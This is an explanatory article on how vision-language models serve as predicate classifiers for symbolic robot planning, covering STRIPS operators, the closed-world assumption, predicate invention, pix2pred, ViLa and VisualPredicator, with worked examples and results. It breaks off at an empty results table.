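# Vision-language models as predicate classifiers for robots: how they work, how they fail and whether people can inspect them

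## From camera images to true-or-false statements

A robot that uses symbolic planning chooses its actions by searching over short statements about the world, such as "the cup is on the table", instead of over joint angles and pixels. The search starts from the statements that are currently true, which the robot can only get from its sensors. Since about 2023, researchers have obtained them using vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text and produce text. The robot's software sends the model a camera image with a question about it and records the reply as true or false. The other parts of symbolic planning are much older.

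### The cup and the cabinet

A robot arm stands in front of a closed cabinet and a table with a cup on it. The goal is for the cup to be in the cabinet.

A predicate is a named property or relation with places for objects. On(x, y) has two places and HandEmpty() has none. Filling the places with particular objects gives a ground atom, such as On(cup, table), which is true or false in a given scene. Suppose an engineer gives the robot six predicates. If only the cup can move, only the table can support things and only the cabinet can open or contain things, the scene has one ground atom for each predicate: On(cup, table), Inside(cup, cabinet), Open(cabinet), Closed(cabinet), Holding(cup) and HandEmpty(). The goal is Inside(cup, cabinet).

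Each predicate needs a classifier, a procedure that takes an observation and the objects in question and returns true or false. Roboticists call this grounding the predicate; without it On(cup, table) is just a string of characters. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, write the step from observation to symbols as a function called ABSTRACT. Slightly simplified, it is

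ABSTRACT(s) = the set of ground atoms whose classifier returns true in s,

where s is the situation as the sensors report it. The result is the abstract state. For the scene above it is

{On(cup, table), Closed(cabinet), HandEmpty()}.

The atoms leave out the cup's colour, its exact position and the way the door swings. This is deliberate, since searching over a handful of atoms takes far less computation than searching over continuous positions, but it also leaves the planner with only the atoms to work from. The number of judgements also grows quickly. With the same six predicates, a kitchen with ten movable objects, three surfaces and two containers has 65 ground atoms, and the classifiers have to judge every one each time the robot assesses its surroundings.

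### From the list to a plan

The robot also has skills, ready-made low-level behaviours such as picking up an object. An operator describes a skill in symbols. Its preconditions are the atoms that must be in the abstract state before the skill can run, its add effects are the atoms that become true, and its delete effects are the atoms that stop being true. This format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, and it survives in PDDL, the language in which most planning software now reads its problems. Three operators are enough for the cup:

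| Operator | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDoor(c) | HandEmpty(), Closed(c) | Open(c) | Closed(c) |
| PickUp(x, y) | HandEmpty(), On(x, y) | Holding(x) | HandEmpty(), On(x, y) |
| PutInside(x, c) | Holding(x), Open(c) | Inside(x, c), HandEmpty() | Holding(x) |

Applying an operator is set arithmetic. If all the preconditions are in the current abstract state A, the next one is

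A′ = (A − delete effects) ∪ add effects,

and every atom that the operator does not mention carries over unchanged. Take PickUp(cup, table). Both of its preconditions, HandEmpty() and On(cup, table), are in the starting state. Removing them and adding Holding(cup) leaves {Closed(cabinet), Holding(cup)}. This turns out to be a dead end. PutInside needs an open door, OpenDoor needs an empty hand, and the robot has no operator for putting the cup down again.

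A symbolic planner is a search program that tries such sequences until it reaches a state containing the goal. Here it returns OpenDoor(cabinet), PickUp(cup, table), PutInside(cup, cabinet). These actions change the abstract state first to {On(cup, table), Open(cabinet), HandEmpty()}, then to {Open(cabinet), Holding(cup)}, and finally to {Open(cabinet), Inside(cup, cabinet), HandEmpty()}. The order of the actions follows from their preconditions, so nobody has to tell the robot to open the door first.

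Preconditions in this format can only require that an atom be present, so "the door is not open" needs its own predicate, Closed. If Open and Closed are judged separately, a state can contain both Open(cabinet) and Closed(cabinet), because nothing in the definition of ABSTRACT rules this out. A planner given such a state will use whichever atom a precondition requires.

Operators are also fairly loose predictions. One may predict that a cup will end up on a shelf when the cup is too tall to fit, because no atom records its height. Silver and colleagues therefore require only that the predicted effects come about in at least one situation, with at least one way of running the skill. Their planner simulates each step, runs the classifiers on the outcome and compares the result with the abstract state that the operator predicted. If they differ, it tries the skill with other settings, such as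 a different grasp, and eventually tries a different plan. Such a system uses classifiers both to describe the starting state and to check progress, and a bad classifier can cause problems at either stage.

### What the list leaves out

The abstract state lists only the atoms that are true. Planners treat every other atom as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977) stated it in *On Closed World Data Bases* for programs that answer questions from a database. If such a program can't find a proof of a positive fact, it assumes the fact is false. Under the open-world alternative, a fact without a proof could still be true or false.

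The closed-world assumption suits a database of airline flights because the airline knows its own timetable, but a camera image can leave out facts that are true. Suppose the goal is Inside(cup, cabinet), and the cup is already in the cabinet with the door closed. The image shows a bare table and a closed door, so a classifier that returns true only for what is visible yields {Closed(cabinet), HandEmpty()}. Because Inside(cup, cabinet) is missing from this set, the planner treats it as false and searches for a way to achieve it. The planner can open the door, but PickUp requires On(cup, table), which is also missing, so Holding(cup) never becomes true. The planner then reports that no plan exists, even though the goal is already met.

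The list omits "the cup is in the cabinet" both when the statement is false and when the image does not settle where the cup is. Robots in kitchens ordinarily face this second case, called partial observability, but the format has no way to record it. A classifier that can signal doubt does not help if the software discards the signal.

### Where classifiers came from before

For a long time, engineers usually wrote by hand the tests that decide whether a predicate is true. A test for On(x, y) might check that the bottom of x is within a centimetre of the top of y and that the centre of x falls inside the outline of y. Anyone can read such a test and dispute it. But it needs accurate object positions, so another system has to locate the objects first, and someone has to write a new test for every predicate.

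Training a network for each predicate avoids the need for a geometric rule but requires labelled images. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) derives the labels from videos of people handling everyday objects, taken from the 20BN Something-Something dataset, where each video shows a known action. If somebody opens a drawer, the action's definition implies that the drawer was closed in the early frames and open in the late ones. The labels are partial, since an action determines only the atoms in its own preconditions and effects. Even so, classifiers trained only on these videos of humans worked well enough to guide a real robot that replanned as it went.

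In both cases a person chose the predicates. Predicate invention doesn't require this. Silver and colleagues gave a simulated block-stacking robot only the two predicates needed to state its goals, On and OnTable, and let a search program find the rest. The program builds candidate rules from a small grammar that lets it compare one numerical feature of an object with a threshold, negate a rule, or require a rule to hold for all objects. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time, and stops when no candidate reduces it further.

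In their worked example, a planner with only On and OnTable produces plans that stack blocks the robot has never picked up. The first added predicate forces the robot to pick blocks up before stacking them, but the plans still include grabbing a block with another on top. A second predicate rules that out, but the plans then have the robot pick up a block while its hand is full. A third predicate prevents this. Over ten runs, the share of new tasks solved rose from 3.2 per cent with the goal predicates alone to 98.4 per cent with the invented ones, against 98.6 per cent for predicates designed by hand. In a simpler pick-and-place task, the program also invented two useful predicates missing from the hand-made set, one for blocks not yet on any target and one for targets still free, and average planning time fell from 0.045 to 0.006 seconds.

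### Names that came last

The search program had no names for any of this. It produced P1, P2, P3 and P4, and Silver and colleagues explain in a caption that these "intuitively represent" Holding, NotHolding, HandEmpty and NothingAbove. An appendix prints the rules from one successful run, in a different order:

| Part it plays in the plan | What the rule tests |
|---|---|
| Holding(block) | the block's height is above 0.875 |
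| NotHolding(block) | the block's height is at most 0.875 |
| HandEmpty(robot) | the finger-joint value is above 0.5 |
| NothingAbove(block) | no block is On this one |

The last rule tests what its name describes. The rule for Holding checks a block's height and does not mention a hand, so it would also return true for a block resting at that height on a shelf. The simulator supplied a feature recording whether the gripper held a block, but in this run the search still settled on height. Apart from a small penalty for complexity, the score rewards only fast planning, so a rule that matches holding in the training examples does as well as one that tests for holding directly. The name "Holding" is the paper's interpretation of the rule's job, and a fair one, but it is wrong as a description of what the rule tests.

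Asking a person to name a concept after a program has formed it is an old idea. *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) describes CIGOL ("logic" backwards), a program that formed new concepts from examples and then asked its human teacher to name them. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) prints part of a session about illegal chess positions. The user enters two positions in which the kings stand diagonally next to each other. The white king is on the fourth rank in the first position and the fifth in the second, and the black king is one rank higher each time. CIGOL first proposes that every position with the pieces on those files is illegal, and the user rejects this. It then proposes that such a position is illegal if a new relation, p39, holds between the two kings' ranks. It prints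 "What shall I call p39?" and the user types "adjacent".

At that moment p39 consisted of two pairs, (4, 5) and (5, 6). "Adjacent" also covers (5, 4), but the program had no such pair. Michie and Hayes-Michie call the relation a partial definition and remark that in another domain the user might have named it "successor", which arguably fits the two pairs better. The teacher chose the name based on what they expected the concept to become. The teacher could at least see both pairs before naming the concept, and could also have rejected it as useless.

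Recent systems still produce predicates without names. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), the action Drop has preconditions labelled P2_1 and P2_2, and readers have to infer what these mean from the actions that make them true. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) trains a network to map an image to a vector of unnamed predicates.

There is some evidence that familiar names help readers. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave 78 students short logic programs defining family relations and asked seven questions about each. Some students saw words like "father" and "mother", while others saw q1 and q2. Average scores were higher with the familiar words for all four relations, though the difference was clearly significant for only one. Students who could correctly say what a program defined also scored higher, 5.75 against 3.08 for the hardest relation, "ancestor",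 but that may only mean that better students did both well. The comparison is also slightly confounded because the version with anonymous relations replaced people's names with letter codes too. The familiar words described the relations correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong name would affect readers.

With a VLM, the name comes before the test. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, for example, put the predicate's name, with descriptions of the objects filled in, directly into the prompt, so the truth value depends on the name's wording. This gives a better reason to expect the name and the test to agree than CIGOL's teacher had. However, while people could read the height rule, despite its doubtful name, nobody can read a VLM's test, because it is spread over billions of numerical weights.

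### What a person can inspect

People who call a symbolic robot "interpretable" may have any of three things in mind, and a system can offer one without the others.

The list of atoms held true is the easiest to check. Suppose the robot leaves the cup on the table and reports success. Anyone with the camera image and the abstract state can see that the list contains Inside(cup, cabinet) while the image shows the cup on the table. They don't need to know how the classifier works, as long as they understand the atoms' names. A list reading P1(cup), P4(robot) couldn't be checked this way until somebody had worked out the rules behind it.

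Finding out why the atom was wrong means inspecting the rule that computes it. A person can read a geometric test or one of the invented threshold rules line by line. For a trained network or a VLM, the practical substitute is to change the image, the lighting or the wording and see whether the answer changes.

The operators are text, no matter what computes the atoms. If PutInside lacked the precondition Open(c), a reader could spot the gap before the robot pushed a cup against a closed door. But taking an operator's words at face value can mislead the reader. "PickUp makes Holding true" seems to be about a hand, when in the run described above it was about height.

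Any system that uses a VLM in this role raises two questions. The first is whether the truth values are right. The abstract state is correct only if every atom in it is correct. A classifier that was right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 65 atoms of the larger kitchen right in only about 27 per cent of images, although many of the errors would concern objects that the plan doesn't involve. The second question is whether an auditor can tell from the predicate names what the system responds to. High accuracy is not enough to show this, because the height rule could match Holding in every scene of a test set and still fail the first time somebody left a block on a high shelf.

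## pix2pred: predicates invented from demonstrations

Silver and colleagues' search program could only test numbers from a simulator, such as a block's height. Those numbers don't show whether a burger patty is cooked or a table has marker scribbles on it, although both are easy to see in a picture. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced pix2pred in *Predicate Invention from Pixels via Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. The system keeps the search but asks a VLM to propose candidate predicates by name, then uses the VLM as the classifier for each one. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, the later version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues also tried it on a real robot.

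pix2pred starts with ready-made skills, a few predicates for stating goals, and between 3 and 12 demonstrations. A demonstration is a series of images, with the name of the skill that ran between one image and the next. From these the system has to work out further predicates and all the operators, so that a symbolic planner can solve tasks longer than any of the demonstrations.

### Proposing candidates

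One of the test environments is a simulated kitchen where a robot makes burgers. In a typical demonstration, it picks up a patty, places it on the grill, cooks it, moves it to the bottom bun and places the top bun on it. The VLM receives all the images in order, with the list of skills. The prompt contains instructions to list first the ground atoms that change when a skill runs, then atoms that stay the same but help to describe the scene, along with synonyms and antonyms of everything. For the cooking step, the VLM proposed raw(patty1) before and cooked(patty1) after, with "grilled" and "prepared" as synonyms and "uncooked" as an antonym.

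The redundancy is deliberate because a later step can discard useless candidates, but nothing in the system can add a useful one that the VLM never proposed. Near-synonyms also give the system several chances to find a word that the VLM applies reliably.

Ordinary software then tidies the list. It deletes atoms that mention objects missing from the demonstration, such as ontop(patty1, pot1) in a kitchen without a pot. Next, in a step called lifting, it replaces particular objects with typed variables, so that cooked(patty1) becomes cooked(?p: patty), a predicate that applies to any patty. Finally, it removes duplicates. In one burger task, these steps reduced 563 proposals to 136 predicates. The same pool also includes threshold rules like those that Silver and colleagues used.

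### Labelling the images

Next, the VLM decides which atoms are true in each image of each demonstration. For the first image, the prompt describes the VLM as a robot's vision system and lists the atoms as strings, such as on_table(patty1). The VLM must answer True, False or Unknown for each atom and explain each answer. It should answer Unknown if the objects are not in the scene or it cannot determine the value. The software treats Unknown as false.

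Pix2pred puts all the atoms into a single query. Athalye and colleagues expect separate queries to give more accurate labels, but the queries would take much longer.

From the second image on, the VLM gets more context:

- the images from before and after the skill
- the skill's name and the objects it acted on
- the VLM's own answer for the previous image, including its explanations.

The VLM has to write down the changes the skill should cause, then the changes visible in the images, and then the value of every atom. In the simulated environments, the images also include the objects' names as labels, and in the burger kitchen the VLM gets a close-up of the objects in use. Athalye and colleagues found that asking for a description of the differences gave much more accurate labels than judging single scenes, though tests on the ViPlan benchmark, discussed later, gave evidence against this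 kind of step-by-step reasoning.

The context has a drawback, which shows in an answer that the pix2pred paper prints from a burger demonstration. The robot has just picked up the top bun.

| Atom | Label before | Label after | Reason the VLM gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooked(patty1) | True | True | it was cooked before the action |
| empty(robot) | True | False | the robot now holds the top bun |
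| free(robot) | Unknown | Unknown | the value was unknown before, and picking something up is uninformative about it |
| busy(robot) | Unknown | Unknown | the same |

Only the reason for empty(robot) mentions anything an image could show. The others refer to the previous labels. The robot presumably stopped being free when its hand went from empty to full, but free(robot) stayed Unknown because it was already Unknown. Once Unknown is converted to false, the robot is neither free nor busy in the abstract state, both before and after the pick.

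The label for cooked(patty1) is probably right, but the same reasoning would also have preserved a wrong label. To catch such errors during training, Athalye and colleagues send a follow-up prompt that warns the VLM that its reasoning sometimes relies on an incorrect earlier value and asks it to check its answer. They omit this check at test time.

The explanations therefore may not show how the VLM chose its labels. It could have written "The patty remains cooked" without using the new image, even though the sentence sounds like an observation. The VLM also writes its answer from start to finish, with each label before its explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the label. The general description of changes at the top of the answer might have. A better check would be to keep the earlier text and swap in an image of a raw patty. If the label stayed True, it would be coming from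 the text.

The skill's name can influence the labels in a similar way. A VLM told that the robot just ran Cook may answer cooked(patty1) whether or not the patty changed colour. This usually does no harm in the demonstrations because the skills worked. At the start of a new task there are no earlier labels or skills, so the VLM has to judge the first scene from the images.

### Learning operators from unreliable labels

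Once every image has labels, each run of a skill becomes a pair of abstract states, one from before it and one from after. The software groups the pairs in which the same skill caused the same changes, ignoring which patty or bun was involved. Each group becomes one operator, with those changes as its add and delete effects.

The preconditions come from the "before" states. A strict intersection keeps only the atoms that are true in all of them, so a single wrong label can remove an atom. In its simulated tasks, pix2pred uses a softer rule that keeps any atom true in at least 80 per cent of these states.

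Suppose the demonstrations include 20 placements of a cooked patty on a bun. In two of them, the VLM wrongly labels cooked(patty) false both before and after the placement. Because the label doesn't change, all 20 cases still belong to the same group. The strict rule drops the atom because it is labeled true in only 18 of the 20 states, and the planner could then put raw patties on buns. The soft rule keeps the atom because 18/20 = 0.9.

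Now suppose that 17 of the 20 buns happened to have sesame seeds and that the VLM had proposed seeded(bun). Since 17/20 = 0.85, the soft rule makes this a precondition too. No skill puts seeds on a bun, so a planner given a plain one would find no plan. The strict rule or a threshold of 0.9 would have avoided this mistake. But if the VLM had mislabelled four patties instead of two, the seeds would have been more common in the data than the real requirement, so no threshold could have kept the requirement and excluded the seeds. A robot could find out which one matters by trying a plain bun and a raw patty, but pix2pred learns only from successful demonstrations.

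If the wrong label appears only before or only after the action, the patty seems to become cooked when the robot puts it down, and the odd case forms its own group. To remove such groups, the software discards any operator that covers less than 5 per cent of a skill's data. A single stray case would be discarded if the skill had 40 cases but kept if it had 20, because it would then make up exactly 5 per cent.

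For the two tasks on the real robot, Athalye and colleagues set these thresholds to 100 per cent and 40 per cent. The first makes the intersection strict, and the second limits each skill to at most two surviving operators. The strict intersection removes coincidences that fail to hold at least once, but keeps any that hold in every demonstration.

### Choosing a few predicates

When Athalye and colleagues used the whole pool of candidate predicates, the system solved none of the test tasks, despite the protection against noise.

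The grouping step explains most of the problem. Two runs of a skill go into the same group only if every change matches, and a mismatch is more likely with a larger pool of predicates. Suppose the labels record the wrong change for 1 atom in 100, independently. Then 97 per cent of skill runs would have no errors with 3 atoms, but only 37 per cent would with 100. The rest would fall into small groups with spurious effects, leaving the planner with many more operators to search through. A dozen demonstrations are also too few to rule out all the accidental preconditions that more than a hundred predicates can produce.

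So pix2pred selects, using the same search for a low estimated planning time as Silver and colleagues. The estimate relies on a simple comparison. For each training task, the software learns operators from the current predicates, lets the planner find a plan, and counts how many actions longer or shorter it is than the demonstration. If the difference is d, Silver and colleagues estimate the chance that the plan would work as

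(1 − ε) × ε^d, with ε = 0.00001.

By this estimate, a plan as long as the demonstration is almost sure to work, while one that is a single action longer or shorter has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The rule is crude, but the demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a shorter plan has probably left out something necessary.

The burger demonstration described above has seven actions. Without a predicate for "cooked", nothing in the operators requires the grill. The planner can skip three actions and produce a plan of four, which has an estimated chance of about 10⁻¹⁵. The score charges 100,000 for failure, so the estimated planning time is about 100,000. Adding cooked brings the plan back to seven actions. If the search creates 500 nodes (partial plans that it considers), and trying out the plan costs another 1,000, the estimate is

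0.99999 × 1,500 + 0.00001 × 100,000 ≈ 1,501.

Silver and colleagues used these cost settings. The full score allows for several plans per task and averages over the tasks. pix2pred can also stop adding predicates once the score falls below a set level, because adding too many fits the noise in the labels.

The calculation gives better scores to predicates that produce plans of the right length, without comparing the labels with the images. Erratic labels usually prevent such plans, so the scoring favours words that the VLM applies consistently. The candidates for patties included clear, cooked, cool, grilling, raw and uncook. The search chose cooked, which the VLM also labelled accurately. But as with the height rule for Holding, a classifier that responded to dark stripes on the patty would score equally well if stripes and cooking always occurred together.

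### Reading the learned operators

Because the predicates have names, a person can read the result. In the three burger tasks, pix2pred needed a way to represent an empty hand and found a different one each time: empty_hands0(robot), a threshold on the gripper's finger value, and clear5(robot). The software adds the number at the end of a name when the VLM uses that name with different kinds of object.

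clear5 is a poor name for an empty hand. The operators for that task also contain Clear(robot), a predicate that the researchers supplied, which means that nothing is on top of the robot. Placing a patty on the grill requires Clear(robot) and makes clear5(robot) true. Readers can still work out what clear5 does, because picking something up deletes it and putting something down restores it. But they learn this from the operators, much as they would with P1 or P4.

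The operators for the two real-robot tasks, which Athalye and colleagues publish on their project page, have more serious problems. In Cleanup, the robot has to clear a table and wipe it with an eraser. The operator for picking an object off a table has the add effect NoObjectsOnTop1(table). This is correct if the table holds one object, as it did when the demonstrator cleared it. With two mugs on the table, the planner would treat the table as clear after the robot lifted the first one. The robot would then wipe around the second mug unless it checked the table again and replanned.

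In Juice, the robot operates a juicer with one cup under the valve for juice and another under the valve for waste. The operator for running the machine requires the waste cup to satisfy IsPlastic0. A glass would presumably work too, but the strict intersection kept "plastic" because it was true in all the cases the operator covers. The same operator requires Functional0(juicer), although a photograph can hardly show whether a juicer works. Picking up a container also does not delete the atom that places it at a valve, so the planner's state still has the cup under the valve while the robot is holding it.

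Because the predicates have names, a person who knows how juicers work can find these errors without running the robot, and can delete IsPlastic0 from the file.

The superfluous preconditions also make perception errors more likely to prevent a plan. Running the juicer has 11 preconditions. Four of them, IsCup0 for each cup, IsPlastic0 and Functional0, describe properties that none of the skills can change. If the VLM wrongly labels one of these false in the starting scene, the planner can't correct it and may find no plan. If the VLM were 97 per cent accurate on each and its errors were independent, it would get at least one of the four wrong about 11 per cent of the time.

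### The alternative: let the VLM plan

The natural comparison is with a VLM that looks at the scene and chooses the actions itself. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, ViLa, in *Look Before You Leap*. They gave GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, an image and a goal, and prompted it for a step-by-step plan. The robot carried out only the first step of each plan. The software then took a new image, added the finished step to the prompt and queried the model again, until it returned "done".

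ViLa has no predicates or operators, so nobody has to choose them. On eight real tabletop tasks that needed common sense about objects and layouts, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 13 per cent for SayCan and 20 per cent for Grounded Decoding. In both of those methods, a text-only language model plans with information from separate perception models. Hu and colleagues also argue that a VLM can cope with hidden objects. If the object it needs is not visible, it may infer that the object is in a closed cabinet and plan to open it. ViLa might therefore find the cup in the cabinet, whereas a planner that treats every missing atom as false would fail.

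Athalye and colleagues tested ViLa both in its original form and with the demonstrations added to its prompt. In the simulated tests, every method could make and execute only one plan per task. Hu and colleagues designed ViLa to receive a new image after each step, which this limit prevented, so the comparison puts ViLa at somewhat of a disadvantage.

Athalye and colleagues first compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with 10 test problems in each of five runs. One task, turning on a stove burner and pushing a kettle onto it, takes only two skills, and ViLa with demonstrations did about as well on it as pix2pred. The other three tasks involve making more or larger burgers than in the demonstrations, with plans of up to 30 skills, and pix2pred did far better on all of them.

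In about half of the burger problems, the robot starts with something in its hand, which never happens in the demonstrations. ViLa tended to repeat the pattern of the demonstrations and tried to pick up an ingredient without first putting down the one it was holding. pix2pred had learned that picking things up requires an empty hand, so its planner had the robot put down the object first.

Taking parts of pix2pred away shows how much each contributes:

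| Version of pix2pred | Result in the four simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Given predicates only | Solved nothing |
| All proposed predicates, with no selection | Solved nothing |
| The VLM selects the predicates itself | Much worse in every task; kept inconsistent extras such as Raw and Available |
| Threshold rules only | Some success with the kettle, failed with burgers |
| VLM predicates only | Worse with burgers, where the VLM judged an empty hand less reliably than a rule about the robot's hand did |

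The most useful result for anyone building a similar system is that the VLM suggested relevant predicates well but was much worse at choosing a compact set that a planner could use. When it chose them, it had no information about how inconsistently it would later label them.

### Results on a real robot

The real robot was Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics with an arm. A person demonstrated the tasks by hand while a camera recorded their point of view. Cleanup had six demonstrations. In four, the person removed an object from a table, picked up an eraser and wiped the surface. In the other two, the person tipped an object out of a narrow bin and put it into another bin. Juice had 10 demonstrations.

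The tests differed from the demonstrations in the objects, the room, the number of objects or the goal. In the hardest version of Cleanup, the eraser was inside the narrow bin. The robot had to tip the eraser out, wipe the table and put the eraser back, and no demonstration combined these steps. A trial counted as a success if the method produced a correct plan, so the results don't measure how well Spot grasped or poured.

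| Task | Human demonstrations | Correct plans, pix2pred | Correct plans, direct VLM planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Juice | 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

These samples are small. If the trials are independent, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.10 for Cleanup and 0.14 for Juice, so neither difference would be very surprising if it were due to chance. Both are more convincing because they are in the same direction as the results of the larger simulated experiments.

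Athalye and colleagues traced every failure on the real robot to a predicate that the VLM misclassified at test time. The simulated failures were similar. Occasionally the VLM mislabelled the starting scene so that a necessary precondition seemed false, and the planner could not find a valid plan. The faulty operators described above therefore didn't cause any of the recorded failures, but the tests may simply have avoided the situations in which those operators matter. In the version of Cleanup with more objects, for example, the robot had to put several things in a bin but didn't have to wipe a table with several things on it.

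The experiments also used models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (introduced that December). Newer models would probably mislabel fewer scenes, but they would not by themselves remove coincidences from the demonstrations.

Even these results required help with perception, because the VLM could not reliably determine whether a cup was under a particular valve of the juicer. The researchers tried several predicate names, including UnderWasteValve, ReadyToReceiveWaste and WithinWasteRegion, but none solved the problem. They eventually marked and labelled the two regions on the table, which they found necessary both for learning a reasonable model and for labelling new scenes. The markings make the name InsideWasteValveRegion0 a little ambiguous, because if somebody moved the juicer and left them behind, the VLM might well still classify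 the atom as true for a cup in the marked area.

People also supplied much of the remaining structure. They described the relevant objects in words, programmed the skills, gave them informative names and divided the demonstrations into one segment per skill. For the real-robot tasks, they capped the VLM's proposals at 25 atoms per demonstration, because it sometimes proposed more than 1,000, which made the search extremely slow.

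pix2pred assumes full observability, meaning that the robot's sensors show everything relevant about the objects. This assumption fails for Spot's hand, which none of the robot's onboard cameras can consistently see. Athalye and colleagues therefore supplied Holding and HandEmpty themselves and excluded every proposed visual predicate that mentioned the hand.

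## VisualPredicator: predicates written as short programs

In pix2pred, a predicate is either a threshold on a number or a name that goes into a VLM's prompt. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a short Python function called a neuro-symbolic predicate. The function can read an object's numerical features, such as the position of the robot's fingers. It can also crop the camera image to particular objects and ask a VLM whether a sentence about them is true. A VLM writes these functions. The system learns from the robot's own attempts, so it needs no demonstrations.

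### Two kinds of predicate

One of the simulated tasks is to cover marked areas of a table with blocks. Slightly simplified, the predicate Holding that the system learned there is

```
def Holding(robot, block):
    if fingers(robot) > 0.5:        # the hand is open
        return False
    picture = crop(image, robot, block)
    return ask_vlm(robot + " is holding " + block, picture)
```

An open hand can't be holding anything, so the function uses the VLM to check the image only when the fingers are closed. Otherwise, it returns false.

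Holding is a primitive predicate, meaning that it works directly on sensor data. A derived predicate works only on atoms that other predicates have already produced. The task called Balance shows why this is useful. The robot has to switch on a machine that works only when two plates carry equal numbers of blocks, and it has to discover this rule for itself. The blocks on each plate form a tower, so only the bottom block touches the plate. The derived predicate OnPlate finds the others:

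```
def OnPlate(x, plate):
    if DirectlyOnPlate(x, plate):
        return True
    for y in stacked_blocks:
        if DirectlyOn(x, y) and OnPlate(y, plate):
            return True
    return False
```

Suppose block A stands on the left plate, B on A, and C on B. C does not touch the plate, but it is on B, so the function calls itself to check B. B is on A, and A touches the plate, so all three calls return true. A second derived predicate, BlocksDistributedEvenly, counts the OnPlate atoms for each plate and returns true if the two counts match.

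Derived predicates can appear in an operator's preconditions but never in its effects. Suppose the right plate holds only block D, so the counts are 3 and 1. The operators for moving C onto D replace DirectlyOn(C, B) with DirectlyOn(C, D). The planner then recomputes the derived atoms, so no operator has to describe how each move affects the balance. The counts are now 2 and 2, which satisfies the learned precondition for switching on the machine.

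Derived predicates make searching harder because the planner's usual method for estimating the distance to the goal does not support them. For Balance and Blocks, a tower-building task, Liang and colleagues used a count of unmet goals instead. In Blocks, the planner expanded about 1.1 million search nodes per task on average and took more than four minutes.

Anyone who reads Python can check this kind of logic completely. BlocksDistributedEvenly counts blocks and ignores their weights, so it would fail on a real balance with unequal blocks. It also returns true when both plates are empty. If perception wrongly reported that A was directly on B and B directly on A, with neither touching the plate, OnPlate would call itself until Python raised an error. Clear, a derived predicate from Blocks, returns true unless some atom places another block on top. If perception misses the upper block, the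 lower one counts as clear because of the closed-world assumption.

### Helping the VLM answer

To help the VLM evaluate primitive predicates, Liang and colleagues number each object in the image, so that block2 refers to a particular block even when several look alike. They crop the image to remove most of the distractions. As in pix2pred, the prompt also includes the previous image, the action the robot has just completed and the atom's previous truth value.

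Knowing the action matters most when the image is ambiguous. If the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug, one image may not show whether the gripper is holding the jug or is just next to it. If the VLM knows that the robot has just completed Pick(jug), it can conclude that the gripper is holding the jug. But that answer comes from the action's name, so the answer is only as reliable as the signal that the pick succeeded. Liang and colleagues assume that the robot always knows whether a skill has succeeded. The VLM may also just repeat the previous truth value, as it could in pix2pred.

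### Learning from failed plans

The robot starts with its skills, the predicates needed to state its goals, and nearly empty operators. In Coffee, where it has to fill cups from a jug, the initial operator for pouring, PourFromNowhere, has no preconditions and makes CupFilled true. The planner's first plan is therefore to pour without making coffee or picking up the jug. The plan fails, and the software records the situation in which it failed.

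Each round of learning continues from there. The robot plans with its current model, carries out the plans and stores the skills that succeeded along with those that failed. If its results have stopped improving, a VLM proposes new predicates in response to three kinds of prompt:

- **Discrimination:** the VLM sees situations in which a skill worked and others in which it failed, and proposes properties that separate them. These should make good preconditions, but VLMs often struggled to spot the differences.
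- **Transition modelling:** the VLM sees images from before and after a successful skill and proposes properties that changed. This is easier, but it misses properties that never change, such as what a block is made of.
- **Unconditional generation:** the VLM extends the existing predicates by logic alone, without any of the robot's data. This is how the system comes up with derived predicates such as OnPlate.

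The system alternates between the first two prompts and uses the third every time it proposes predicates. For each proposal, the VLM still writes a name and a plain-language description first, then turns them into code that tests whether the predicate holds.

The software next has to choose among the candidates. Early on there may be no successful plans, so it can't use pix2pred's estimate of planning time. Instead, it learns operators from a set of predicates and scores the set by

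(share of past attempts whose outcome the preconditions predict correctly) − α × (number of predicates),

where α is a small constant. Suppose the robot has tried to pick up a block 20 times and failed 8 times because its hand was full. An operator without preconditions predicts success every time and is right in 12 cases, which gives 0.6. With GripperOpen as a precondition it is right in all 20, which gives 1 − α. If the VLM had to judge the hand from images and got two of the failures wrong, the score would be 0.9 − α. Once the robot has found enough successful plans, the software switches to the estimate of planning time.

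The learner also searches for the shortest preconditions that separate successes from failures. This addresses pix2pred's problem with accidental preconditions, such as the plastic cup. With one cup to fill, every successful pour happens while the jug is full and still in the machine, so intersecting the conditions shared by successful pours keeps both. A robot with several cups would then put the jug back in the machine before each pour, nearly doubling the length of the plan. Pouring from an empty jug fails wherever the jug is, so the learner keeps only the condition that the jug is full.

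Short preconditions have the opposite weakness, since they may omit a real requirement until a failure reveals it. In one Coffee run, the system began with 800 failed plans and took eight rounds of learning to reach zero, by which point it had selected 9 predicates from 46 candidates. That many failures do little harm in a simulator, but with a real robot they would cause many spills.

The operators also treat every effect as immediate, so switching on the machine fills the jug at once. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps predicates as Python programs but adds processes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. Each process has conditions, effects and a learned distribution of delays, so the planner can have the robot wait or do something else in the meantime.

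### Results in five simulated domains

Liang and colleagues tested VisualPredicator in five simulated domains, on tasks with more objects and more complex goals than the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over five random seeds with 50 test tasks per seed. "Features only" is a version of the system whose predicates can use numbers such as object positions but not VLM questions or derived predicates.

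| Domain | VisualPredicator | Features only | Hand-made model | Before learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
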